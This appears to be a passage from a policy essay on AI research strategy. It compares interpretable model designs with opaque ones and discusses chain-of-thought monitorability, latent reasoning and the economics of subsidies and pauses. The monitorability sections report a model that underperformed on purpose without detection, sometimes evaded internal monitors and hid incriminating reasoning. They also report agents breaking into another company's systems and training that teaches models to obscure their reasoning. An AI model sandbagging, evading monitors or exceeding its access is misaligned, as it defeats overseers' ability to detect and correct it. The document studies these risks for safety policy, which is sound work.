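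FlexOlmo does the same job as an ordinary language model, and its results don't suggest that it needs many times the compute. But each expert is an opaque network. The modules are divided by who owns the training text, not by the role each plays in reasoning, so removing one controls what data the model has learned from without explaining what the model does. Gao and colleagues similarly warn against confusing mixtures of experts with their own sparse models, since almost all the weights in an ordinary expert are nonzero.

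### Putting a checker around an opaque model

In 2024 David Dalrymple, Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and others proposed another modular design, guaranteed safe AI, which has three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI's output meets the specification.

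Suppose an AI schedules a power grid. The world model would contain equations for the lines, the power stations and uncertain demand. The specification might cap the yearly chance of any line overloading at one in a million. The AI proposes a schedule with a proof that it meets the specification. The verifier, a much smaller program than the AI, checks the proof and accepts or rejects the schedule, so nobody needs to understand how the AI found it.

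In mathematics, simple programs can already check the work of opaque models. In 2024 Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad by using an opaque network to search for proofs in Lean, a language in which a small program checks every step. Engineers have also long proved properties of chip designs and critical software.

The physical and social world is much harder, because a proof about the grid covers only what the world model contains. It does not cover a software attack that the model leaves out. For tasks such as giving advice or negotiating, no one knows how to write an adequate specification. The extra work is also hard to express as a compute multiple, because most of it is likely to be expert time spent writing models and specifications, which AI may eventually reduce.

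Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) set aside £59 million for Safeguarded AI, a programme Dalrymple designed to develop this approach. It planned to fund mathematical tools for writing world models and specifications, AI systems that could use those tools, and trials in areas such as energy. ARIA appears to have since dropped its plan to fund a dedicated organisation for the AI systems and shifted its emphasis towards the tools, because it thought general models from leading companies were improving fast enough to use them. If so, a public programme that began by trying to develop its own line of AI research now depends on the dominant line for AI capable of using its tools.

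Bengio's proposal, Scientist AI, separates understanding from action. One part would produce theories that explain the available data, and another would use them to answer questions with calibrated probabilities. The system would have no goals of its own. It could also act as a guardrail by estimating the chance that another AI's proposed action would cause harm and blocking the action if that chance is too high.

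In 2025 Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build Scientist AI. By then he and his colleagues had published only a design and a research plan, so there was no measure of how much more compute it would need to match an opaque model. As a guardrail, Scientist AI would run alongside the agents that companies already sell. As a research tool it could replace some of them, but customers who want software that takes actions would still need something else.

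### Replacement or accessory?

Whether these designs are substitutes for opaque models or complements depends on what would happen to demand for them if opaque models got better.

Demand for tools that explain opaque models after training would probably rise, because there would be more valuable models to explain, so these tools complement opaque models. The weight-sparse work is partly a complement too. Gao and colleagues train a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their internal signals layer by layer. They find a feature in the more readable sparse model, change it, and use the bridges to make the corresponding change in the dense model. In one test, this made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted text with a single quotation mark. In another, the effect was weaker. They suggest building such sparse models for narrow but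 important behaviour, such as deception, as evidence that a dense model is safe.

The verifier in guaranteed safe AI becomes more useful as the model proposing solutions improves. Steerling's concept layer and PRISM's prototypes sit on top of a standard transformer, so a company could add either without giving up opaque scaling. A model that people can read all the way through is the closest to a real substitute, but it also has the largest multiple. Interpretable models are already substitutes on tabular data, but the people who use them there don't need a language model.

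Whether a temporary intervention is enough depends on how much users need readable parts. If companies cannot deploy opaque models in hospitals or power grids without them, research on those parts should pay for itself once they become the bottleneck, as with complements in the climate model. If customers will buy opaque models without them, a funder would have to keep paying for the research, or a regulator would have to keep requiring readable parts. Courts bought COMPAS even though a few rules could predict about as well, which suggests that buyers often don't insist on readability.

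### Borrowing from opaque models, and growing

All of these teams relied heavily on the leading branch of AI research. Gao and colleagues trained on Python code written by versions of GPT-4. Madsen and colleagues used text that others had filtered for training ordinary models, instruction data from the OLMo 3 project, and much of LLaDA's recipe for instruction training. Ley and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4 to name their prototypes. Mack and colleagues credit Claude Opus 4.6 with suggesting the mathematical construction that keeps their features apart.

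Some knowledge also passes from interpretable models to opaque ones. The failure that Gao and colleagues predicted from a sparse circuit also appeared in dense models, and the bridges are meant to transfer more such findings. In Donald's model, this two-way borrowing makes the effects of a temporary push fade. Nobody has measured how strong the borrowing is in AI. It looks strong for concept layers, which reuse nearly the whole transformer, and weaker for sparse weights, which cannot use the fast block arithmetic that opaque models rely on.

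It is less clear whether any of these designs improves faster than opaque models as it grows. Steerling's error scaled with computation to the power −0.072, compared with −0.053 for its opaque twin, although Guide Labs' summary describes the two slopes as the same. Madsen and colleagues attribute the difference mostly to a fixed overhead, since the concept part makes up about 89% of the weights in a ten-million-weight model and only 4% in Steerling. The advantage should therefore fade once that share is small. For the ParityTransformer, the ratio of training text fell from 9.4 to 6.7 as the models grew about sixfold, which is encouraging, but the two pairs of models differ in design as well as size.

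Weight-sparse models become both more capable and easier to read when they are made wider with the same number of nonzero weights. But that number limits how much they can learn, and their circuits become harder to read beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so their compute multiple over equally capable dense models has not yet fallen with size. Testing whether it can fall would require training each design at several sizes and publishing the multiple at each one, measured against the dense model that reaches the same ability with the least compute.

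## Readable reasoning: keeping a safer branch that is already in use

Unlike interpretable designs, which have to catch up with opaque models, written reasoning is already used in the leading commercial models, although the networks that produce the text are still opaque. A temporary measure would therefore have to protect an existing lead, and it would succeed if developers kept their models reasoning in text after the measure ended.

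### Why models write out their reasoning

A language model runs its network once for each token it produces, and the fixed number of layers limits how many steps it can do in sequence during one run. The model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps, which Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares to jotting down the working in a hard maths problem. To multiply 37 by 48, a model might write that 37 times 50 is 1,850, read that back as input, subtract 74 and write 1,776. This splits a calculation that may be too long for one run into steps that each fit into one.

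When producing later tokens, the network can also use internal numbers it computed for earlier ones, so the text is not the only channel. But that information can only move up through the layers, so a long chain of steps, each depending on the one before, has to go through the text.

Developers can therefore have a person or a second AI model read the text for signs that the model intends to misbehave. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that this can be far more effective than watching only its actions and answers. After OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems in July 2026, investigators relied heavily on the agents' chains of thought to work out what had happened.

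### How much of the computation the text reflects

Monitors see only part of a model's reasoning, because the model can leave out anything it doesn't need to write down. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic tested this by adding hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

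Using a hint takes very little thought, so this is close to the worst case for a monitor. The evidence from harder tasks is more encouraging. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) cites earlier work in which models needed the chain of thought to complete sufficiently difficult tasks, which forced them to show their reasoning. A monitor is therefore most useful against misbehaviour that takes a lot of planning, and it may miss harmful acts that take almost none. Any advance that lets a model do more without writing out its reasoning increases the range of harmful acts a monitor may miss.

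The same paper proposes a way to track the problem that takes few resources. Another language model scores each chain of thought for legibility (whether a reader can follow it) and coverage (whether it contains the reasoning someone would need to reach the answer). Neither score proves that the network used the steps it wrote.

### Reasoning without text

In ordinary written reasoning, the network's last layer produces a long list of numbers, the model turns that list into one token, and the token goes back in as input. Coconut, which researchers at Meta published in 2024, feeds the list straight back into the network several times before the model returns to text and gives its answer. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (2026) describes Coconut's training, which begins with written reasoning and gradually replaces written steps with these latent ones. A 2025 method called CODI instead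 trains a model to compress its own written reasoning into latent steps.

Developers want latent reasoning mainly because written reasoning is slow. Written reasoning can run to tens of thousands of tokens, and the time it takes grows in proportion to its length. According to *Assessing Adversarial Robustness of Latent Reasoning Models* (2026), latent methods typically use only about ten latent tokens.

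Coconut's results were mixed. On school mathematics problems, a small model (GPT-2) that reasoned in text got 42.9% right with 25 tokens per problem, while Coconut got 34.1% right with about 8. On logic puzzles that require searching through many possible paths, Coconut scored 97.0%, compared with 77.5% for reasoning in text, and again used far fewer tokens. Training is still difficult. The problems that *Latent Thoughts Tuning* (2026) tries to solve include instability and feature collapse, in which the latent states lose the differences that make them useful.

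Two newer techniques are more immediate threats to monitoring because they keep the written reasoning but let the model do more work outside it. A looped transformer, a design also called recurrent depth, passes its internal numbers through some layers more than once before producing a token. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model...* (Kahn, 2026) reports studies in which looped models matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computation.

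Those savings are not automatic, and a developer probably has to train a model with loops to gain much from them. Digisensus' *Looping transformers on the most popular open-source models* tested loops on two finished models without retraining them and found no improvement. In the 2026 paper it followed up, the same method raised a small model's score on a knowledge test by 2.6 percentage points and a larger model's by at most 1.1.

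The other technique is the *Full-bandwidth transformer* (2026). At every step it feeds the network both the last token and the previous step's final internal state. The internal state carries most of the signal, and the token only adjusts it. The model still writes what looks like a chain of thought, but its reasoning no longer has to appear in that text. The developers say the method adds no overhead at run time and works with vLLM, a program many companies use to serve models.

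#### Measuring the hidden part

*Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026) defines a measure of how much reasoning a model's design could allow without people being able to read it. Opaque serial depth is the length of the longest path through a model's computation that does not pass through something people can interpret, such as written text. The formal version counts elementary operations, but the table illustrates the idea by counting layers in an imaginary 100-layer model.

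| Design | Longest path without readable text, in layers |
|---|---|
| Standard transformer that reasons in text | 100 |
| The same model with every layer looped twice | 200 |
| Ten latent steps before the answer, as in Coconut | About 1,100 |
| Internal state passed along for 10,000 tokens | About 1,000,000 |

*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) specifies what counts as readable text. The model must have learned to produce the text by imitating human material, and developers must not add new symbols without human meanings or train the model to use words as a code for its internal states. An outsider who knows the design and the training plan can therefore work out a model's opaque serial depth before training starts. Among models with public weights, the paper finds that this depth mostly follows the number of layers and has grown slowly.

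The measure's weakness is that it doesn't account for ordinary reinforcement learning, even where such training makes the text unreadable in practice. A low depth means that a model has to write a lot down, but people may still be unable to understand or trust what it writes.

*How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) concludes that one diffusion language model, despite its unusual design, keeps most of the transparency of ordinary written reasoning. It warns that heavy reinforcement learning could make future models less transparent.

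### The warning in 2025

In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) described reasoning in human language as a rare opportunity for oversight. The group included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, the UK AI Security Institute and several independent groups. They said that monitoring, like every other known method, would miss some misbehaviour, and that developers should use it alongside other safety measures.

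They called the opportunity fragile and expected several pressures to erode it:

- More reinforcement learning that rewards only results could let the writing drift away from ordinary language, since nothing rewards the model for staying readable.

- Developers might reward chains of thought that look good. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk by one of the lead authors, the speaker cites research at OpenAI showing that if developers use a monitor's verdict as a training reward, the chain of thought becomes harder to monitor. The model can learn to stop writing down what the monitor objects to.

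- Training can shape the reasoning indirectly, for instance when developers reward attractive final answers and the same habits spread to the text before them.

- The field might move to architectures that reason in latent space. The speaker thought this probably the most worrying.

The paper asked developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models. It did not ask them to rule out latent reasoning. Its authors included Jakub Pachocki, chief scientist of OpenAI, which became the first test case for the request.

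### GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September 2026 the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in its new model, GPT-6 Astra. Pachocki did not deny it, but said that the depth of the model's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Hashim points out that this suggests Astra still has to write down much of its reasoning. A factor of two in layers is like the step from the first row of the table to the second.

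Two days later OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was better at controlling what it wrote in its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform without detection and sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid reasoning inside unrelated text, and inferred that the risk might be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

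Most of these results come from tests in which people instructed the model to hide something. In its ordinary alignment tests, OpenAI found Astra less likely than Sol to break security restrictions. Even so, a model that behaves better on average can be more dangerous when it misbehaves, if nobody can detect the misbehavior.

*OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (Understanding AI) cites an independent test of how well models reason without writing anything down. Astra's odds of completing a task were 8.6 times those of the next-best model, Fable 5.1. If Fable succeeded on 20% of such tasks, for example, Astra would succeed on about 68%.

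OpenAI's later study *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) suggests that the loops are not the only reason models become harder to monitor. It examined two imperfect proxies for monitorability: how well models reason without a chain of thought and how well they can control what they write in one. Some changes to the architecture improved reasoning without a chain of thought, and so did lower perplexity, meaning better text prediction after the first stage of training. Reinforcement learning and training on text from other models could increase control over the chain of thought. OpenAI concluded that models will become harder to monitor as developers scale them up. A ban on latent architectures would therefore slow the loss of monitorability but not stop it.

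#### Restraint in training

The way developers score models can also make the models' reasoning less readable. In much of today's reinforcement learning, another language model, the grader, decides the reward. OpenAI says it doesn't show the grader the chain of thought, so that training doesn't reward models for writing thoughts that look acceptable.

The company has had trouble keeping to this. It disclosed that graders had seen the chains of thought during some of the training of recent models, apparently by accident. It presented evidence that this had not damaged monitorability, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reviewed the disclosure and mostly agreed with the analysis. Whether training damages monitorability may depend on the kind of reward. *Predicting when RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that models learned to obscure their reasoning in some experiments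 but kept it legible in others, and offers a framework for predicting which will happen.

This form of restraint takes little effort, since a developer can usually grade the answer and leave the reasoning ungraded. But outsiders can't see whether a company keeps to it, and an ordinary software bug can break it.

### Christiano's case for language-model agents

Paul Christiano, who then led the Alignment Research Center, made an influential argument for protecting this branch in a July 2023 forum post, *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. He compared a large network that does most of the work internally with an equally capable agent that is built from a smaller network, breaks a task into steps, and writes its plans and intermediate results in ordinary language.

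Christiano thought the agent was safer for three reasons. People can check the steps as well as the outcome. Developers can judge each step by whether it makes sense, so they depend less on rewarding whatever leads to a good final result. A smaller network has less capacity to plan a deception without writing it down. He also worried that if researchers neglected agents, abilities would build up unused in large networks and then appear suddenly once somebody built a good agent.

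The argument depends heavily on comparing systems of equal ability, but developers have not held ability constant. They built better agents and larger networks at the same time. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reports OpenAI's published figures for how well its models predict text, on a logarithmic scale where lower is better. The figures fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. According to OpenAI's findings, that improvement also helps models reason without writing their reasoning down. Work on agents made AI more useful, which may well have paid for some of the scaling that Christiano hoped agents could replace.

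In 2023, agents were mostly programs that prompted a model trained to predict text. Developers now train agents with reinforcement learning on long tasks and reward the result, which brings back the pressure that Christiano expected agents to reduce. Agents also now write so much text that other AI models do most of the reading, so the quality of oversight depends on those models too.

These objections seem stronger against the forecast than against the comparison. A smaller network that has to write out its plans still looks easier to oversee than a larger one that doesn't, if the two are equally capable. The hope that investment in agents would lead developers to choose the smaller network has failed so far.

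### Proposals for keeping reasoning readable

Delaney, Guest and Araujo wrote an early report for policymakers, *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*. One of them explains in *On keeping chains of thought monitorable* that the report concentrates on architectures that use no written reasoning, because people cannot yet interpret a model's internal states well. Later proposals differ in what they would restrict.

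| Proposal | What developers would do | What it would restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum, an industry body | Publish monitorability scores and prefer not to train chains of thought to look nice | Some training rewards |
| *Transparency Disclosures* | Give outsiders access to chains of thought and report four indicators | Nothing directly |
| Redwood Research | Report opaque serial depth, submit evidence to outside review and publish a policy on trade-offs | Nothing directly |
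| Three former OpenAI researchers | Avoid any development that further reduces monitorability | Training and architecture |
| Pachocki | Agree on common limits until monitoring improves | How capable the next model can be |

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026) qualifies its advice on training with "all else equal", which leaves companies free to decide when competition justifies an exception. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* recommends that companies disclose two indicators of the chain of thought's quality (whether it is natural and whether it is faithful) and two of how much monitoring helps. Its audit found that none of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed all four.

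Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) goes into the most detail about checking. It would cover unreleased models as capable as the best public ones from six months earlier, because a company can drop a design more easily before it has built products on it. Outside assessors could interview employees and give them a way to report false statements, without needing to see the design. Reviews would happen regularly, for example every six months, and possibly whenever a new method greatly increased the depth.

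Disclosure alone would not stop a company willing to publish bad results. OpenAI reported Astra's decline in full and released the model the same day.

#### Limits until something better exists

Korbak, Balesni and Jasmine Wang joined OpenAI after working on the 2025 paper, and OpenAI fired them around the start of October 2026. In an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they argue that companies should not go ahead with developments that further reduce monitorability while safety depends on it. Korbak believes that OpenAI dismissed him for raising such concerns. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, the company replied that the three had mishandled sensitive information and that their safety concerns played no part in the dismissals. OpenAI agreed with them that preserving monitorability requires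 an industry-wide commitment.

On 22 November, Pachocki proposed how that commitment could work. Developers would agree not to go beyond certain levels of perplexity and other measures until their ability to monitor AI reached a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. He did not say what the first limit should be or when it would apply, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development*. Eight days later, OpenAI's chief executive and president proposed that the first threshold should test whether developers can reliably monitor a model. They said the company's pause in September had put it at a competitive disadvantage and gave this as a reason for common rules, as Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports. No other developer had agreed to Pachocki's limits when he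 published them.

A limit on perplexity would be an unusual way to protect readable text, but it would act on one of the causes that OpenAI identified. Pachocki notes that written reasoning makes models more capable without lowering perplexity, which he lists as a weakness of the measure. That may be an advantage here, because companies under the limit could still improve their models by having them reason longer in text, roughly the direction Christiano favoured. They could also add loops or latent feedback, so the limit would need an accompanying rule on depth. It would also need a common test, because developers measure perplexity on different texts.

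### Could a temporary measure be enough?

Even without a rule, there are reasons to keep written reasoning. Developers use it to find faults in training, and agreed measures could make it harder to abandon, much as shared benchmarks continued after DARPA stopped leading them. OpenAI has published the data and code for many of its monitorability tests so that other companies can report comparable scores. Outside assessors are also starting to rely on readable reasoning. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four of them, and one, Apollo Research, will examine whether the reasoning behind an attempt to undermine safeguards would be detectable. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but says they provide less access than OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

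Text is also easier to share than internal states. A developer can train a new model on reasoning that people or older models wrote, but one network can't use another's latent states without a translation. Training models to reason in latent states is also still unstable. If a few years of restraint allowed companies, insurers and regulators to build their procedures around written reasoning, a developer that dropped it would lose the benefit of those procedures.

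However, latent methods can borrow nearly everything from the branch they would replace. Coconut starts from a model that already reasons in text, and the full-bandwidth transformer runs on existing serving software. In Donald's climate model, lasting conditions decide the outcome when branches borrow that much. One such condition is that a company keeps the savings from a more efficient design, while much of the benefit of monitoring goes to other people. Kahn mentions that companies also benefit commercially from hidden reasoning because competitors find it harder to copy a model by training on its chain of thought.

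Astra is some evidence for this view. OpenAI, its developer, had publicly committed to monitoring, and OpenAI's chief scientist had helped write the 2025 warning, but the company still adopted a technique that makes the text less necessary. The step was small, and OpenAI says this was deliberate. Several critics told Kahn they worried less about Astra itself than about other companies following and going further.

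However, the depth of open models has grown slowly, although their developers are under no binding rule to limit it. Written reasoning may be the better method for now and need no protection, but developers also had little to adopt before practical latent feedback appeared in August 2026. If open-weight companies adopt latent feedback within a year or two of seeing it work at scale, restraint at the largest laboratories would preserve written reasoning only in their own models, and those laboratories would lose customers.

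A short period of restraint is therefore unlikely to be enough if an efficient latent method works well and monitoring still depends on text when the period ends. Restraint would then have to last as long as the method remained more efficient. Under Pachocki's proposal, the limits would end once developers had another way to monitor models, whether or not developers would keep using written reasoning without them. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) suggests one candidate as a fallback, a second model that translates internal states into text. Sheffield and colleagues would not count such a translation as readable reasoning, because their rules forbid training a model to encode its states in words, so developers would need separate evidence that it was accurate. If no new monitoring method passed that kind of test, limits meant to be temporary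 would have no end date.

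## How large and how long an AI intervention would have to be

Unlike readable reasoning, interpretable designs would need support until they caught up with opaque models. The climate model's duration rule gives a rough idea of how long that would take, but for AI the result is only an illustration because nobody has measured most of its inputs.

### The years it takes to close a gap

Let M be the compute multiple. Let a be the factor by which the lagging branch becomes more efficient each year, so that a = 3 means it needs a third as much computation as a year earlier to reach the same performance. Let b be the same factor for the leading branch. The lagging branch catches up after

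years = ln M / ln(a/b)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The research organisation Epoch AI has estimated that language models become about three times as efficient each year. If an interpretable design with a multiple of 100 improved at that rate while opaque models stood still, it would catch up in 4.61/1.10, or about 4.2 years. The table keeps a at 3 and varies the other two numbers.

| Compute multiple at the start | Years if opaque models stand still | Years if they improve 2 times a year | Years if they improve 2.5 times a year |
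|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (a guess for Steerling-8B) | 1.0 | 2.7 | 6.0 |
| 10 (about that of the ParityTransformer) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 12.6 |
| 100 (low estimate for weight-sparse models) | 4.2 | 11.4 | 25.3 |
| 1,000 (high estimate for weight-sparse models) | 6.3 | 17.0 | 37.9 |

Epoch AI's figure describes the mainstream field, which works mostly on opaque models, so applying it to interpretable designs is a guess. A small field may improve faster because easy improvements remain, or slower because it has fewer researchers. Opaque models stop improving only if every researcher leaves them, as in the climate model, so the first column of years is a best case.

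The difference between the two rates matters most. In the 11.4-year case, the time would halve if the true multiple were 10 instead of 100. It would more than double if opaque models improved by a factor of 2.5 a year instead of 2, and it would rise to 20.6 years if the interpretable branch improved by a factor of 2.5 instead of 3. If both branches improved threefold a year, the gap would never close. Researchers have published estimates of the multiple but not of how it changes from year to year, which matters more.

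An improvement that helps both branches raises a and b equally, so it doesn't shorten the time. Because Steerling-8B reuses nearly the whole transformer, much of its future progress may come from such improvements.

Waiting also lengthens the intervention. If the interpretable branch made no progress for a year while opaque models doubled in efficiency, a multiple of 100 would become 200, and closing the gap would take 13.1 years instead of 11.4. The intervention could be shorter if buyers permanently accepted three times the computation in return for a system they could inspect. Support could then stop once the multiple fell to 3, which would save 2.7 years when opaque models double in efficiency each year, whatever the starting multiple.

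AI systems that do research could also change the timescale. If both branches made three years' progress every year, the 11.4 years would shrink to 3.8. If these systems mainly helped the leading branch, as in most uses reported so far, the gap would widen.

#### The size of the subsidy

In the climate model, the size of the subsidy needed also depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution. The figures here treat the compute multiple as a gap in machine quality and ignore progress within the period. With an elasticity of 3, a researcher on a branch with a multiple of 10 would earn about a twentieth of what a researcher on the leading branch would earn, so the subsidy would have to be about 20 times the researcher's own profit. With a multiple of 100, it would have to be over 460 times. With an elasticity of 1.5, the subsidy would be only about 1.2 times profit for a multiple of 10 and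 3.6 times for a multiple of 100.

At 460 times, the market contributes almost nothing and the funder is paying the salaries and the computing bill. For weight-sparse models, it would therefore make more sense to budget by the number of researchers and chips than by a percentage of profits.

### When improving the leader is better insurance

A government would first want to know whether the lagging branch is worth funding. Gans examines that choice in a model with two research paths, A and B, and two periods. Each success on a path raises its quality by one step. Firms differ in which path suits them, and they can switch freely. Scientists earn money only from improvements made in the current period, and everyone on a successful path shares the reward equally.

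Let s be the share of scientists on path A, and h(s) the chance that a path succeeds with that share. When neither path is ahead, scientists split evenly. If only A succeeds in the first period, they move in the second until the expected reward on both paths is equal:

(h(s)/s) × ½ × (1 − h(1−s)/6) = (h(1−s)/(1−s)) × ¼ × (1 − h(s)/3)

The fractions ½ and ¼ are the total rewards, in steps of quality, for succeeding alone on the leading path and the lagging path, respectively. The last factor on each side adjusts for competition if the other path also succeeds.

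Gans does not choose a formula for h, but h(s) = √(s(2−s)), which rises steeply at first and then flattens, fits his assumptions. With this formula, 82% of scientists work on the leading path, but total output would be highest if 67% did. Too many choose the leading path because each scientist looks at the average reward there and ignores how much the lagging path loses when one of its few scientists leaves. The best share is still above half because more firms use what scientists on the leading path produce.

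Gans then assumes that either path may turn out to be harmful in a way nobody can foresee. The damage is worth more than one step of quality but less than two, so a harmful technology is worth using after two improvements but not after one. If the damage is 1.2 steps, for example, a harmful leader at two steps still gives a net benefit of 0.8, while a harmful laggard at one step gives a net loss of 0.2.

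Society can therefore insure itself by developing an alternative, or by improving the leading path until its benefits outweigh the damage. When each path has an even chance of being harmful, Gans finds that the market puts too many scientists on the leading path if the damage is at least 1.5 steps. If the damage is smaller, the market may put too few scientists on it.

He also compares four responses once a regulator learns that the leading path is harmful:

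- A ban on research does worst. Scientists leave the path, but firms go on using the harmful version they already have.

- A ban on use does better. Scientists move to the alternative and nobody uses the harmful version.

- A tax equal to the damage does at least as well as a ban on use, because firms can still adopt a much improved version. But firms that choose the untested alternative pay nothing for the chance that it is harmful too.

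- Liability, under which firms pay for whatever damage occurs, does at least as well as the tax, since it makes users of both paths consider the risk.

If the damage exceeds two steps, no version of a harmful technology is worth using and the case for bans becomes stronger. For AI, the main question is probably whether the damage would be that large. People can follow Gans's ranking if they expect opaque models to cause costly but bearable accidents, but not if they expect a catastrophe. Gans also caps firms' payments at the value they gained from the technology, and no company could pay for a disaster that killed many people.

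Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, arguing that AI needs regulation in addition to liability. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone gives companies the wrong incentives.

The model is also of little use for studying tipping. It ends after the second period, so a regulator cannot use it to find out whether research would stay on a new path once support stopped. Gans does mention a difficulty that applies to temporary measures. A regulator may promise to ban a harmful technology in order to move research elsewhere, then be unwilling to carry out the ban. Scientists who expected this would stay where they were.

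### When cheaper computation lowers safety

A government could also give developers cheap computation. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers who race to build a powerful system and divide the computation they buy between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning is its share of everyone's total performance. The equations are

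p = B × Xp^β

s = A × Xs^α × p^(−θ)

Here p is performance, s is the odds that the developer avoids causing a disaster, and Xp and Xs are the computation spent on performance and safety. A and B are constants, and α and β measure how well safety and performance respond to computation. The important number is θ, which measures how much harder safety becomes as performance rises.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5 and a developer quadruples both kinds of spending. The odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 4^(α−θβ), so they rise by 41% if θ is 0.5 and fall by 29% if θ is 1.5. Jensen and colleagues find that when developers are identical, more expensive computation makes a disaster less likely exactly when θ is greater than α/β, which is 1 in this example. Under those conditions, a general subsidy for computation would make a disaster more likely.

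A small subsidy to a single developer can lower safety because it intensifies the race. A very large one makes a disaster very unlikely, since rivals can no longer compete and the favoured developer can be careful without losing the race. Jensen and colleagues also find that it usually helps to subsidise a developer who thinks safety is much more expensive than its rivals do, but subsidising one who is only somewhat more cautious often makes things worse.

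Their model has only one kind of AI, so it doesn't cover a choice between branches. By analogy, a design that stayed understandable as it grew would have a lower θ, and cheap computation for it would be less risky. Weight-sparse models become harder to understand beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, so today's designs may not have that advantage. This is a reason to give computation to particular experiments, such as training one design at several sizes, rather than to a laboratory because it says it cares about safety.

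### What each instrument changes

The duration rule can be used to compare the instruments, because each one changes a different number in it. Nobody has tried these instruments on competing AI designs, so the entries in the table are based on the historical cases, the models and inference.

| Instrument | What it does to the gap | What may remain afterwards | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research grants | Speed up the lagging branch | Trained people and published methods | Rivals borrow the results, and no company may build on them |
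| Subsidised computation | Speeds up the lagging branch, if developers use it there | Trained models and tuned recipes | Developers may spend it on performance |
| Government purchasing | Lets a less efficient design earn money before it catches up | Companies with a product and customers | One buyer's needs may decide the design |
| Shared tests of interpretability | Reward progress that efficiency figures leave out | A test that others can run without the funder | Developers may learn to pass the test without becoming easier to understand |
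| Liability | Makes risky systems more expensive on every branch | The law itself, if legislators keep it | Companies cannot pay for the largest disasters |
| Pause | Slows the leading branch | Little, unless researchers spend the time on the alternative | Rivals may continue, and unused chips accumulate |

Grants and computation speed up the lagging branch but don't slow the leading one, while a pause only holds back the leading one. Combining them has a large effect because the rule depends on the difference between the two branches' rates of progress.

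Suppose again that the multiple is 100, and that grants let the interpretable branch improve threefold a year while opaque models improve twofold. Catching up would take 11.4 years. If a restriction slowed the improvement of opaque models to 1.5-fold a year, it would take 6.6 years. If buyers were also required to accept three times the computation, it would take 5.1 years, but that requirement would have to be permanent, because buyers would otherwise return to opaque models when it ended.

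Unlike the other four, shared tests and liability don't need the government to choose a design, which is partly why DARPA's competitions lasted. Liability gives developers a reason to use interpretable parts only if those parts prevent accidents. But courts act after the damage, so liability probably gives little support to a design that needs ten years of research before anyone can sell it.

### The pauses and pacing proposals of 2026

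Several measures from 2026 look like temporary interventions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei proposed that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, with oversight from outside evaluators, while training continued. He thought that an extra year or two before AI became critically capable could greatly reduce the risk. He had seen little sense in a slowdown in 2023 because models were then too weak to reveal much about how later ones would misbehave. This is in tension with the duration rule, in which waiting always makes the intervention longer, because the climate model leaves out what a government might learn by waiting.

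The timing also depends on how developers would use the extra time. Anthropic had planned to begin pretraining its next model in November, but by late that month it had put this off until January 2027. It wanted the extra time, six weeks or more, to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. According to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference, and was moving more than 100 others. Small-scale research continued.

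Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the period could grow. Amodei wants a law that requires a wait of 60 to 90 days.

If researchers spent a halt on an interpretable design that improved threefold a year, and opaque models did not improve at all, a 14-day halt would reduce the design's compute multiple by about 4%, six weeks by 12%, and 90 days by 24%. One year would divide it by 3 and two years by 9, which is enough for a design like Steerling-8B and perhaps for the ParityTransformer. These figures are upper limits, because none of Anthropic's measures stops research on opaque models.

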